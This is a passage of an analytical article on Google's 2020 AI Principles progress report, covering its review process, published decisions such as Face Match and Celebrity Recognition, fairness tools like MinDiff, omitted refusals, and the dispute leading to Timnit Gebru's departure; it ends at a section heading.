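# Google's 2020 AI Principles Progress Update

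## Google's AI Principles and its review process by 2020

Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* is a 22-page report on how the company applied its AI Principles, the ethical charter for AI it published in June 2018. The report covers staff training, research and software tools, the internal review of projects, and Google's work with outside groups. Google wrote the report and published it on its own website, and the text mentions no outside audit.

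The PDF has no publication date. Google calls it the "December 2020 End-of-Year report" in a blog post on its progress in 2021. The report was public by 12 January 2021, when Dean, the head of Google Research, pointed readers to it in *Looking Back at 2020, and Forward to 2021* (Dean, 2021). No available source shows whether it came out before or after 2 December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, co-lead of the company's Ethical AI team, announced her departure after a dispute over a research paper.

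### Origin and text of the AI Principles

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned. Management resisted at first, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019 with no follow-on contract, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

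Six days after Greene's announcement, chief executive Sundar Pichai published the AI Principles. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* for the Arms Control Association, recounts the events in that order and interprets them as a sign that Google's workforce could influence the company's priorities. Frey (2020), a director at Google Cloud, says in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* that drafting began in mid-2017, before the Maven contract existed, and Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) gives the same year. These accounts can both be true, since a draft may well have existed when the protest began, and the protest may have determined when the principles were published and how firmly they dealt with weapons. But Google's statements date from two and three years after the event, and the company had an interest in not appearing to have acted under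 pressure from its staff.

Pichai's post lists seven objectives. AI should benefit society, with likely benefits that substantially exceed the foreseeable risks, and should avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, particularly around characteristics such as race, gender, income or belief. Developers should build and test it for safety, keep it accountable to people through feedback, explanation, appeal and human control, and design it with privacy in mind. Google also committed itself to scientific excellence, through open inquiry and intellectual rigour, and to making AI available only for uses that fit the other principles. It said it would judge uses by four factors: the technology's main purpose and how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful one, whether it is unique or widely available, the scale of its impact, and whether Google is supplying a general tool or building something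 custom. The shorter version in the 2020 report omits these factors.

Google also named four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm (where there is a material risk, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it);
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people or directly help others to do so;
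- surveillance technologies that violate internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

These exclusions are narrower than they first look. The exclusion for overall harm is a balancing test, and the one for surveillance depends on norms that Google did not list. In the same post, Pichai said that Google would continue working with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. At the time, Greene's division was pursuing a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud contract. Castelino thought it unclear whether the principles would keep Google out of other programmes like Maven. Because the wording is so open, much depends on who interprets it and how. Google replaced the list with three broader headings in 2025; principles.design's *Google AI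 Principles* has the current wording.

### Progress reports and an outside council, 2018 to 2020

Google first reported on its reviews in a December 2018 blog post marking six months of the AI Principles. It had completed more than 100 reviews. Google said that most of the projects fit the principles, and that reviewers had modified some and held back a small number. It also promised to set up an external advisory group alongside the internal reviewers.

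Google's external advisory council lasted nine days. Walker (2019), Google's president of global affairs, announced it on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Its eight members included a behavioural economist, a philosopher, a former diplomat and the head of a drone company. Google planned to hold four meetings in 2019, starting in April, and publish a summary of the discussions. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*, thousands of employees signed an open letter calling for her removal over her views on transgender people, gay rights and immigration, and another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. On 4 April Google ended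 the council, saying it was "going back to the drawing board" and would look for other ways to get outside opinions.

Meredith Whittaker, a Google employee who worked on AI ethics and had helped organise staff protests, wrote in an internal letter that after Google decided to disband the council, it told her to give up her AI ethics work if she wanted to stay at the company. Kowitt (2019) reported in *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* that Google denied any retaliation.

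Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update*, the first full report, came out in mid-2019. It reported that the number of reviewed projects had risen to "hundreds" over the year, and it included 79 research papers, 12 open-source tools and some worked examples of reviews. Walker and Dean signed a blog post that followed on 9 July 2020; Eponymous Pickle's *Responsible Innovation* (2020) records the date and names. The post announced the Equitable AI Research Roundtable, a quarterly meeting with academics and leaders of community organisations. The roundtable was the closest successor to the disbanded council, though its members advised on general questions and had no vote on any project.

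The 2020 report repeats much of the July post. Both report more than 200 research papers and describe the same reviews of celebrity recognition and speech synthesis. The reported number of tools fell from 14 in July to 11 in December, probably because the later figure includes only open-source releases.

The 2020 report covers the roughly eighteen months since Google's "1 year update" of mid-2019, rather than the calendar year, and several of its items date from late 2019. Google reviewed "hundreds" of projects in the twelve months to mid-2019 and "hundreds" again in the longer period that followed, so it is unclear whether the pace of reviewing rose or fell. The report also omits the rough breakdown of reviews by outcome that Google had given in December 2018.

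### How an AI Principles review worked

Project teams handled ordinary ethical questions themselves and could consult specialists in privacy, security, law or fairness. The formal AI Principles review was for projects in sensitive fields or projects whose ethical issues or remedies were less clear. The reviewers held office hours for smaller questions.

A project could enter the review in two ways. Any employee could request a review of a product, a research paper, a partnership or just an idea. Reviewers also searched upcoming research and customer deals for projects with heightened risk. The second route matters because a team with a doubtful project has little reason to volunteer it. Google does not say how many reviews began each way, what share of its AI projects it reviewed, or whether a team could launch without a review.

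The reviewers then worked out which principles applied, weighed the scale of the likely benefits and harms, and searched for similar earlier cases. Google's slides of 25 November 2020 for a Japanese ministry, *Putting our AI Principles into practice*, compare this to case law. Earlier cases were useful because the principles are too general to settle much on their own. Frey wrote that she had tried to draw up an ethics checklist and found it impossible, because the answer depends on how technology, data and use combine in each case. Reviewers could also consult Google's codes of conduct, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Freedom House's country ratings for political freedom and Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index. The last two assess countries, which suggests that it mattered where a system would be used as well as what it did.

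When reviewers saw a problem, they asked for technical tests, such as a check for unfair bias, and consulted experts, mostly Google employees, on ways to reduce the risk. Google's undated one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, says reviewers consult trusted outside advisers only "if necessary". The project team then changed its plans in line with the advice. By Google's account, leadership signed off on the agreed changes, which became part of the product's development plan. It is less clear how binding the advice was before then. Synced (2020), reporting on a press briefing that October, wrote that product teams decided for themselves whether and how to adopt AI Principles processes.

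The central reviewers decided most cases. Cases that were especially hard or could affect several products went to a council of senior executives, who could change the project significantly or stop it. Decisions from either level could enter a library of case studies for later reviewers to consult, and Google says that staff revisited these precedents regularly. Repeated cases about one technology could also lead the council to set a company-wide policy, as happened with speech synthesis.

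### Who sat on the review bodies

The Responsible Innovation team carried out the central reviews. In the 2020 report, Google calls it the "central review team" and, in places, the "central operations team". Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) uses the second term for Responsible Innovation. The team's members were user researchers, social scientists, technical experts, ethicists, human rights specialists, policy and privacy advisers and lawyers, some part-time. They also consulted Google's employee resource groups, which bring together staff from underrepresented communities. The team had started in 2018 with half a dozen full-time employees; Google gave no headcount for 2020.

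The 2020 report does not name the executive council or list its members. A year later Google identified it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives. So the hardest cases went to people who ran the businesses that stood to gain from approval, or who worked alongside those who did. They also had the authority to stop a project, which an outside panel would have lacked. In 2018 and 2019 Google had described another group, between the reviewers and the executives, made up of senior experts from across Alphabet, its parent company. The 2020 report does not describe a separate body of that kind.

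Google Cloud, which sells AI to other companies, ran two review committees of its own. One examined AI products in development and, according to Frey, comparable products already on sale. The other examined deals for custom work with individual customers, well before they were signed. Andrew Moore of Google Cloud told Fortune (2022) that this deal review was called Lemonaid. Members of the Responsible Innovation team took part in Cloud's reviews to keep decisions consistent with the rest of the company.

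Accounts of the deal committee differ. Insurance Journal's *How Big Tech Ethics Panels Are Putting Brakes on AI* (2021) reports that about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted on a proposed deal in October 2020. Google's 2021 report describes a committee of four senior executives, all of whom had to agree. Either Google reorganised the committee in between or one of the accounts conflates Cloud's two committees. Frey says the standing members came from across Google and ranged from people early in their careers to senior executives.

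All of these bodies were made up of Google staff. Outsiders gave advice when Google invited them, as it did the nonprofit BSR for a human rights assessment of one product, but they took no part in the decision. After the 2019 council collapsed, Google gave no one outside the company a standing role in the review.

### Training

Google's review process relied on employees to raise concerns. The main course that prepared them for this, AI Principles in Practice, taught them to recognise possible conflicts with the principles and report them. It began in late 2019 as an in-person pilot, which more than 2,000 people completed before the pandemic closed the offices. An hour-long online version followed in spring 2020. By the time of the 2020 report, over 10,000 employees had taken the course.

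Alphabet (2021) reported 135,301 employees on 31 December 2020. The 10,000 were about 7.4% of that workforce, and the 2,000 in the pilot about 1.5%. The shares for Google alone would be slightly higher, since the total includes Alphabet's other companies. The total excludes contractors and temporary staff. Not all of the 10,000 were volunteers, because Google had made the course mandatory for Cloud staff who deal with customers. By July 2020, 5,000 Cloud employees had already taken it, which would be up to half of the December figure. Starting with Cloud was sensible, but it leaves perhaps 5,000 trained people in the rest of the company, where most of the research and consumer products came from.

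An older course on technology ethics did worse. By mid-2019 about 200 people had taken it in person, and Google hoped that thousands would take a self-study version by the end of that year. In July 2020 Google reported that a little over 800 people had taken its technology ethics training.

### Responsible Innovation and the Ethical AI team

The Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed other people's projects, was separate from the Ethical AI team, the research group that Timnit Gebru led with Margaret Mitchell. Responsible Innovation belonged to Global Affairs, Walker's department, and its head was Jen Gennai, who had co-written the AI Principles, according to Machine Learning Week's *Jen Gennai*. The Ethical AI team belonged to Google Research, under Dean, and produced papers on subjects such as bias in facial recognition and algorithm auditing. Google drew on that work for the 2020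 report, whose appendix of publications includes four papers that Gebru co-wrote, three of them with Mitchell. The report does not name either of them elsewhere or mention their team.

The dispute over Gebru's paper arose in publication review, the internal approval researchers needed before submitting work outside the company, not in an AI Principles review. Some papers also went through a sensitive topics review, which reportedly began in June 2020. In 2021 Google merged its responsible AI research groups into one organisation but left Responsible Innovation in charge of the project reviews.

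## Project decisions and fairness tools in the 2020 report

Google describes four decisions from its AI Principles reviews in the 2020 report. Three are worked examples: facial recognition in a home device, a celebrity recognition service and a research paper on deepfakes. The fourth is the company-wide policy on speech synthesis. All four decisions were approvals with conditions.

### The four published cases

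The Nest Hub Max is a 10-inch smart display with a camera. Families who shared one wanted it to show each person their own settings, and the Nest team proposed recognising people by their faces as well as their voices. Google worried that people might find the facial recognition feature, called Face Match, intrusive at home, and that it might work less well for women and people of colour, as some such systems do.

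Google left Face Match off by default. Before turning it on, users see a notice about how the feature handles their data, and they can later opt out and delete their face data. The device stores an encrypted model of the face and does the matching itself, so after setup it sends no video or images to Google. Google does not explain what the device sends during setup. It also does not discuss visitors, whose faces the camera presumably has to examine to identify them as strangers.

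To address the second concern, Google tested the model over several rounds for differences by gender and skin tone. The report gives no error rates from before or after those rounds and no limit on how large a difference Google would have accepted, so readers cannot check the result.

Celebrity Recognition was meant for media companies that wanted to search their film archives for well-known people, but similar software loaded with other faces could be used to track anyone. In 2018 the executive council had backed Google Cloud's proposal not to sell general-purpose facial recognition and had advised the team to look for narrow uses instead, of which Celebrity Recognition was the first. Google commissioned a human rights impact assessment from the nonprofit BSR, and the council approved the product before its release.

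The executive summary of BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) describes risks besides surveillance. (An API lets a customer's software use Google's.) The industry had no agreed definition of a celebrity, so children could end up in the database. Famous people could also become targets of harassment or of faked content made with the labelled images. BSR recommended a narrow definition, an opt-out, vetting of customers, and terms of service that limited what footage customers could search.

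Google launched the service with all four safeguards on 30 October 2019. According to Barnes and Schwartz's *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers* (2019), it recognised a fixed list of several thousand actors and athletes, and customers could not add anyone, even for private use. Google staff checked each applicant by hand to confirm that it was an established media company, or a partner of one, with an approved use. The fixed list is probably the strongest safeguard, because it limits what the software can do even if a customer ignores the terms.

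The protection is incomplete. BSR wanted the definition of a celebrity to respect informed consent, and Google responded by including only people whose profession involves seeking public attention. This infers consent from a person's job, so an actor who has never heard of the service stays on the list until they ask to be removed. BSR also warned that Google had little insight into how customers would use the product, so it recommended regular feedback sessions and training for customers. Its summary includes no commitment from Google on either.

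Google lists a grievance mechanism among the BSR recommendations that the product team adopted. BSR had addressed that recommendation to media companies because it assumed celebrities would find it easier to complain to them. Google may have set up its own channel later, but the launch post mentions only the opt-out form.

Google paid for the assessment, though BSR kept editorial control. BSR did not examine performance data, which went through a separate review, so its assessment cannot show whether the software misidentified some racial groups more often than others. Google reports "extensive fairness testing" of the product but again publishes no results.

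The deepfake case concerned a paper by Nicholas Carlini of Google and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley. Early in 2020 they found five types of attack that could defeat a leading detector of faked images. Carlini asked for an AI Principles review before publication. The findings could help people evade detectors, but they could also help others build stronger ones. Reviewers allowed the paper, which the two presented at a computer vision workshop, but withheld the model used in the research. Google says it did this "to ensure" that nobody could use the model to evade detectors. Withholding it makes misuse harder, but a skilled reader of the paper might still be able to build something similar.

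In its July 2020 post, Google lists the risks of speech synthesis as voice mimicry, impersonation, media manipulation and defamation, and the benefits as better interfaces and accessibility. Google executives approved the technology for the company's products, with user consent and with privacy and security measures on the device. They refused to open-source the models because others could use them for deepfakes.

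Google had already said in its mid-2019 report, after reviewing a single research paper, that it did not plan to open-source such models or the code for building them from arbitrary recordings. The later reviews turned that position into a company-wide rule, which is the clearest example in the 2020 report of how the precedent system works.

### Refusals missing from the report

Google does not say how many projects it rejected, and "hundreds" of reviews is too vague to show how typical these four were. In 2020, Google Cloud stopped a whole class of projects, those building custom AI to judge whether people or businesses are creditworthy. A reader of the 2020 report could still reasonably conclude that reviewers attached conditions to projects and never stopped one.

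Google disclosed in its 2021 report that Cloud's product committee had considered creditworthiness products in 2019 and decided against them, because a system built with the data and technology of the time could disadvantage people by race or gender. The committee confirmed the decision in mid-2020. In September 2020, a financial firm asked Google Cloud for a custom system to help it decide whom to lend to. Cloud expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted to enter it, according to a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal (2021).

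The deal committee voted unanimously against the project in October because it concluded that a system trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination. The committee had turned down three similar proposals over the previous year, including one from a credit card company and one from a business lender. Frey and her counterpart in sales wanted a general ruling, and the committee decided to refuse all such deals until researchers had found ways to address the bias. The policy was still in force when Google published its 2021 report.

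The report also omits the executive council's 2020 decision to hold back new services that infer feelings from faces, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. Kahn (2022) reported in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires 'Iced Tea' and 'Lemonaid'* that Google Cloud also declined to build a system that would judge callers' stress from their breathing and tone of voice, but did not date that decision.

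It is unclear why Google left out the credit decision. The vote came before the December report, and confidentiality does not seem to have prevented disclosure, since Google described the policy a year later without naming any customer. Reuters had already published the story by then. The omission weakened Google's case, because turning down a potentially large business is better evidence that the reviews influenced decisions than any of the four approvals.

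### Fairness Indicators

Reviewers who suspected unfair bias needed a way to measure it. Fairness Indicators, a tool Google released in late 2019, calculates a classifier's error rates separately for each group of people. A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories, such as toxic and harmless comments. According to the *Fairness Indicators* guide from TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine learning project, the tool was built for very large datasets, on which many earlier tools worked poorly. By the time of the 2020 report, two dozen internal product pipelines used it, including some at YouTube, Google Cloud and Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online harassment.

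For example, suppose a developer tests a toxic comment filter on 1,000 harmless comments from each of two groups, and it wrongly removes 80 from group A and 30 from group B. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments removed, which is 8% for group A and 3% for group B, so the filter is almost three times as likely to remove a harmless comment from group A.

An overall error rate can hide this gap. In the test, the combined rate is 5.5%. If group A wrote only one in twenty of the harmless comments on the real site, the combined rate there would be 3.25%, close to group B's rate. Sample size also matters. With 1,000 comments per group, the five-percentage-point gap has a margin of error of about two points. With 100 per group, the margin would be about six points, so the developer could not rule out chance.

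Fairness Indicators does not correct a gap or determine how large a gap is acceptable. It also requires the developer to know which group each test comment belongs to.

### MinDiff

MinDiff, which Google released in November 2020, is designed to reduce such gaps during training. One older remedy is to set a different removal threshold for each group after training. Prost and Beutel (2020), in *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*, explain that this is often impossible in a real product because the system would need a group label for every user it evaluates. MinDiff needs group labels for only part of the training data and none once the model is in use.

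A model normally learns by reducing a "loss", a number that grows as its predictions get worse. MinDiff adds a second term. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, give a formula that amounts to:

Total loss = L(f(X), Y) + λ · MMD(f(X₀), f(X₁) | Y = 0)

Here f(X) stands for the model's scores, Y for the correct labels and L for the ordinary loss. X₀ stands for the examples from outside the group in question, and X₁ for those from inside it. The condition Y = 0 restricts the comparison to examples whose correct label is negative, which in the comment filter are the harmless comments. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much weight fairness gets relative to ordinary performance.

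Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two sets of scores are. It adds the average similarity between scores within each group, then subtracts twice the average similarity between scores from different groups. In the main version, the similarity of two scores a and b is exp(−(a − b)²/l²), with l set to 0.1. Scores that differ by 0.05 have a similarity of 0.78, and those that differ by 0.2 have one of about 0.02. The terms cancel if the two groups have the same distribution of scores, and the penalty grows if harmless comments from one group tend to score higher.

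Matching the whole distribution matters because a filter removes every comment that scores above some threshold. If the distributions match, the filter removes the same share of harmless comments from each group, whatever the threshold. An earlier version of MinDiff penalised only the correlation between scores and group membership, which could leave the distributions different even when their averages matched.

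Making a model fairer with MinDiff can reduce its accuracy. Prost, Qian and colleagues tested both versions on census records of about 40,000 people, with a model that predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Without MinDiff, the model was 84.5% accurate, and the false positive rates for men and women differed by 12 percentage points. At its strongest settings, the correlation version reduced the gap to 2 points, but accuracy fell to about 65%. The MMD version reduced the gap to less than 1 point and kept accuracy above 83%.

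The researchers also tried MinDiff on a classifier in use at Google. With the correlation version, the classifier's false positive rate was 5.22 times as high for the protected group as for the majority. With MMD, the ratio fell to 2.82. Performance on the main task did not suffer. In a production recommender system, the correlation version cut a measure of unfair ranking by 60%, and MMD cut the remainder by 65%, to about 14% of its original level.

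In a comment filter, lower accuracy could let more toxic comments through, and those comments may target the groups that the developer wants to protect. The formula makes this trade-off explicit through λ, but someone has to choose its value, and TensorFlow's guide to MinDiff leaves the balance to the product's owner.

Outside researchers later found a more basic limit in MinDiff, which helped small models but did almost nothing for models large enough to memorise their training data. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) tested it on two sets of images, one of birds and one of celebrities. A model that makes no errors in training has no gap in errors between groups there, so the penalty has nothing to correct, and the unfairness appears only on new images. In the celebrity set, where the task was to identify blond hair, only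 6% of the blond people were men, and ordinary models made far more mistakes on them than on blond women.

Veldanda and colleagues also found that MinDiff worked on large models, and made them fairer than the small ones, when they stopped training early or kept the ordinary loss from falling to zero. Their results suggest that developers cannot assume that turning on MinDiff is enough to make a model fair, particularly if it is a large neural network. Google's 2020 report describes MinDiff without this warning.

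### Model cards and ML Fairness Gym

Developers can use a model card to publish the kind of figures that Fairness Indicators produces. Google compares the cards to nutrition labels. Each card describes what a model is for, how well it performs, including for different groups, and where it is known to fail. The idea came from a research paper published in early 2019. Over the following year, Google published prototype cards for the face detection and object detection features of its Cloud Vision service, and the 2020 report lists OpenAI and Salesforce among the organisations that had adopted the format. Google therefore had a standard way to publish Face Match's error rates by skin tone and gender, but the report contains no card for Face Match.

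Google Research's *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* acknowledges that making a model card takes considerable work. The Model Card Toolkit, released in July 2020, automates part of it. TensorFlow's *Using Model Card Toolkit for TF Model Transparency* (2020) describes three components: a fixed list of fields, code that fills them in and displays the card, and a component that copies information from the stored record of how developers built the model. The third saves the most labour but can copy only what that record contains. Developers still have to judge which uses are unsuitable and which groups to test.

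ML Fairness Gym simulates the effects of automated decisions over time. Google Research's *ML-fairness-gym* gives the example of a bank that accepts or rejects loan applicants, whose credit scores then rise or fall depending on whether they repay. A developer can use the tool to check whether a lending rule that looks fair at first makes groups more unequal after many rounds of lending.

Google no longer maintains the Model Card Toolkit. It handed the project to volunteers, according to codesue's *Model Card Toolkit is now part of TFX Addons*. The code has been read-only since 27 September 2024, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, lists its last change as July 2023. ML Fairness Gym appears dormant, since Ecosyste.ms showed no changes after March 2023 when it last checked in April 2025.

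TensorFlow still has online guides to MinDiff and to Fairness Indicators, which it labels a beta release. No available source confirms that Google was still maintaining either tool in 2026. The MinDiff method was still used in research in 2025, when *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* implemented it alongside other fairness algorithms, using new code and extending the penalty to more than two groups.

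### Counts and endnotes

Google reports more than 200 papers and articles on AI ethics, fairness, explainability, privacy and security. The increase from 79 papers in the 2019 report is smaller than it looks, because the later figure covers about eighteen months instead of a year and includes "articles". At the 2019 pace, eighteen months would have produced about 119 papers.

The appendix lists 48 papers, less than a quarter of the total, so readers cannot check the full figure. The total is plausible, though. A later Google post again reports more than 200 papers over twelve months, and the 2021 report gives more than 500 since 2018, roughly the sum of the separate figures. Google seems to define the field broadly. One listed paper, on a method called ReMixMatch, is about training models with few labelled examples and has no obvious connection to ethics.

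The report's "eleven new open-source tools" match the eleven entries in the appendix, but not all of the entries fit that description. Explainable AI with Google Cloud is a commercial service. Responsible AI with TensorFlow is a collection that includes Fairness Indicators, which is also listed separately. If Google reduced the count from 14 in July by leaving out commercial products, it did not do so consistently.

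The first four endnotes do not properly support their claims:

- Note 1 follows a claim about improving fairness at scale but leads to a software library for privacy. Google cites the same library in note 8, where it fits.
- Note 2 follows a claim about fairness without demographic information but leads to the MinDiff paper, which requires that information for part of the training data. The appendix lists a more suitable paper, *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*.
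- Notes 3 and 4 give the same address for two different claims, one about building ethical principles into models and the other about designing interpretable systems.

The MinDiff paper would fit the first claim, so the notes may have shifted by one place during editing. The mistakes look clerical, and the appendix contains papers that fit at least some of the claims. But these four notes are the only references for the report's main research claims, and anyone at Google who had followed the links before publication would have noticed the problem.

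## The research review dispute and the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Google's publication review checked researchers' papers for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. In 2020 Google added a "sensitive topics" review for papers on certain subjects. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (23 December 2020) describes the new review, drawing on internal webpages, correspondence and interviews with staff. Three employees said it began in June.

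### The sensitive topics review

The new procedure asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing any of dozens of listed subjects. The list included face and sentiment analysis, China, Israel, the oil industry, religion, location data and self-driving vehicles. It also included content recommendation systems such as YouTube's, bias in Google's own services, and the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation.

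Google explained on one of the webpages that "seemingly inoffensive projects" could raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Some review for these issues is reasonable, since legal advice on a study of location data may protect the people in the data as well as the company. But the changes Reuters uncovered mostly affected how papers described Google's technology and its risks. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

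The clearest case is a paper on recommendation systems. Shortly before publication in the summer of 2020, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The authors then removed every reference to Google products. In the draft, they had raised concerns that the technology could promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation, but in the published version they wrote instead that it could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content.

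The other changes that Reuters describes were smaller. A paper on understanding foreign languages ended up with a milder reference to mistakes by Google Translate, according to one source, though it still mentioned having to fix inaccurate translations. Another paper reported that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter book. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, the researchers removed a passage on how such leaks could break copyright or European privacy law.

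That last paper is probably the one Nicholas Carlini protested about. According to Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), Carlini sent a long internal email about changes company lawyers had made to a paper on large language models, and compared the changes to "Big Brother stepping in". Carlini also co-wrote the deepfake paper that Google presents in the 2020 report as an example of a successful AI Principles review.

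Reuters does not establish that the new procedure caused all of these changes, and some came from managers who intervened late. Google's caution about such research also predates June 2020. Simonite reports that the company delayed its first paper on fairness in machine learning, published in 2016, for months while managers debated whether to discuss the subject publicly. Still, four staff researchers told Reuters they believed Google was starting to interfere with important studies of possible harms. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said that blocking papers for reasons unrelated to good peer review would be "a serious problem of censorship." Google declined to comment.

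Google does not mention the sensitive topics review in the 2020 report, although the review had been running for about six months. A description of it would have belonged in the chapter on internal processes, which covers reviews of research as well as products. Google also restates its commitment to "open inquiry" in the report.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models, systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce fluent writing. Two of Google's responsible AI teams had attended, but nobody had invited the Ethical AI team, which was studying the technology's possible downsides. That month Gebru contacted Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, and they decided to write a paper. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought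 in Mitchell and three other members of the team.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* takes its title from a comparison between a language model and a parrot, which can repeat words without knowing what they mean. The paper reviews earlier research, with 128 references, and contains no new experiments. It raises four concerns, which MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* summarises from a draft.

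One concern was the carbon emitted in training large models. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited an estimate that training a version of BERT, the Google model that helps run its search engine, produced 1,438 pounds (about 650 kg) of carbon dioxide equivalent, nearly as much as a return flight between New York and San Francisco. The estimate was 626,155 pounds for a model built with a method that needed much more computation. The paper argued that wealthy organisations gained most from such models, while climate change harmed marginalised communities most.

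They also objected to the training data. Text from the internet includes racist and sexist language and underrepresents people with little internet access, and the collections are too large to check properly. Their third concern was that pursuing ever larger models drew effort away from systems that might understand language or learn from smaller, better-chosen collections. The fourth was that people can mistake fluent text for meaningful text, which makes the models useful for spreading misinformation and their mistakes harder to notice.

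An academic who saw the submitted paper told Simonite that it was "middle of the road". But the paper mentioned BERT more than a dozen times, and Google was working on more powerful successors.

### From approval to departure

Gebru submitted the paper for publication review on 7 October 2020, and it was approved shortly after midnight, according to The Verge's *Timnit Gebru's team at Google is going public* (2020). The authors then sent it to a conference on fairness and technology. Gebru told Dean about the draft that month, and he replied that the subject was not his area but that he would learn from reading it. She also told the communications department and Marian Croak, an engineering executive on the executive council. Croak said the paper sounded interesting and asked for a copy.

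About six weeks after the approval, Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia told Gebru to either retract the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving.

Kacholia also gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a list of the paper's supposed flaws, which he was to read to Gebru but not send her. According to Gebru and her notes from the time, the unnamed critics thought the paper treated its subjects "casually" and painted too bleak a picture. They also claimed that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid these problems. Google later said that managers had not been more open because they feared Gebru would spread the feedback around the company. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper instead of withdrawing it.

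On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave the company, after taking time to make sure her team would not be too unsettled.

The second email went to an internal list for women and their allies at Google Brain, her team's AI lab. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains the full text. Gebru described the order to retract the paper and accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices". She urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because managers faced no consequences for missing their targets. She also urged them to look for ways to pressure the company from outside.

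Kacholia answered on 2 December that Google could not agree to the conditions. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote, and she called parts of the message to the list "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru heard the news when a member of her team wrote to ask whether she had resigned. That evening she announced on Twitter that Google had fired her.

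### Where the accounts differ

Dean told staff in an email the next day that Gebru had set conditions for staying and had said that, if they were not met, she would leave and "work on an end date". He wrote that Google accepted "her decision to resign". Gebru says that she had offered to negotiate a leaving date after her holiday and that Google dismissed her before she could.

Both sides therefore agree that Gebru threatened to leave if Google refused her conditions, but they disagree about whether this was a resignation. Google could fairly take the threat seriously, but it chose to end her employment at once, and Kacholia justified this partly by citing an email that contained no offer to resign, so "fired" is the more accurate word. Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits* also argues that, under California law, an employer who immediately dismisses someone who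 has given a future leaving date has fired that person. Gebru had not yet named a date, so the rule may not apply.

Dean also wrote that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice when Google required two weeks, and that they had submitted the paper without waiting for feedback. But he acknowledged in the same email that the paper was approved before they submitted it. Gebru's team replied in a public letter on 7 December that there was "no hard requirement" for two weeks' notice. According to data the team had collected, most approvals came right before the deadline and 41% after it. The Verge (2020) saw the internal analysis behind these figures.

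The figures show that Google did not usually enforce the two-week rule. They do not rule out that it was stricter with papers that touched on its main business. But late notice cannot explain why Google ordered the authors to withdraw the paper six weeks after approving it, instead of asking them for changes.

Dean's other complaint was that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", especially newer work on making large models more efficient and less biased. MIT Technology Review found that the draft mentioned several efforts of both kinds but argued that they had not gone far enough. Dean may have been right that the coverage was too thin, but "ignored" overstates it. Bender said she was open to adding references. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature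 review". The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021.

It is still unclear who decided against the paper, or why. Gebru blamed racism, sexism and censorship. One employee familiar with research reviews told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Others suspected that rival responsible AI teams, with closer ties to Google's products, thought Gebru's group was intruding on their territory. Gebru's relations with management were already poor because she had repeatedly criticised how Google treated women and Black employees. An anonymous Google researcher called her behaviour "very far outside the norm". These explanations are compatible, and none is supported by firm evidence. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the sensitive topics review.

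### The team's demands and Mitchell's dismissal

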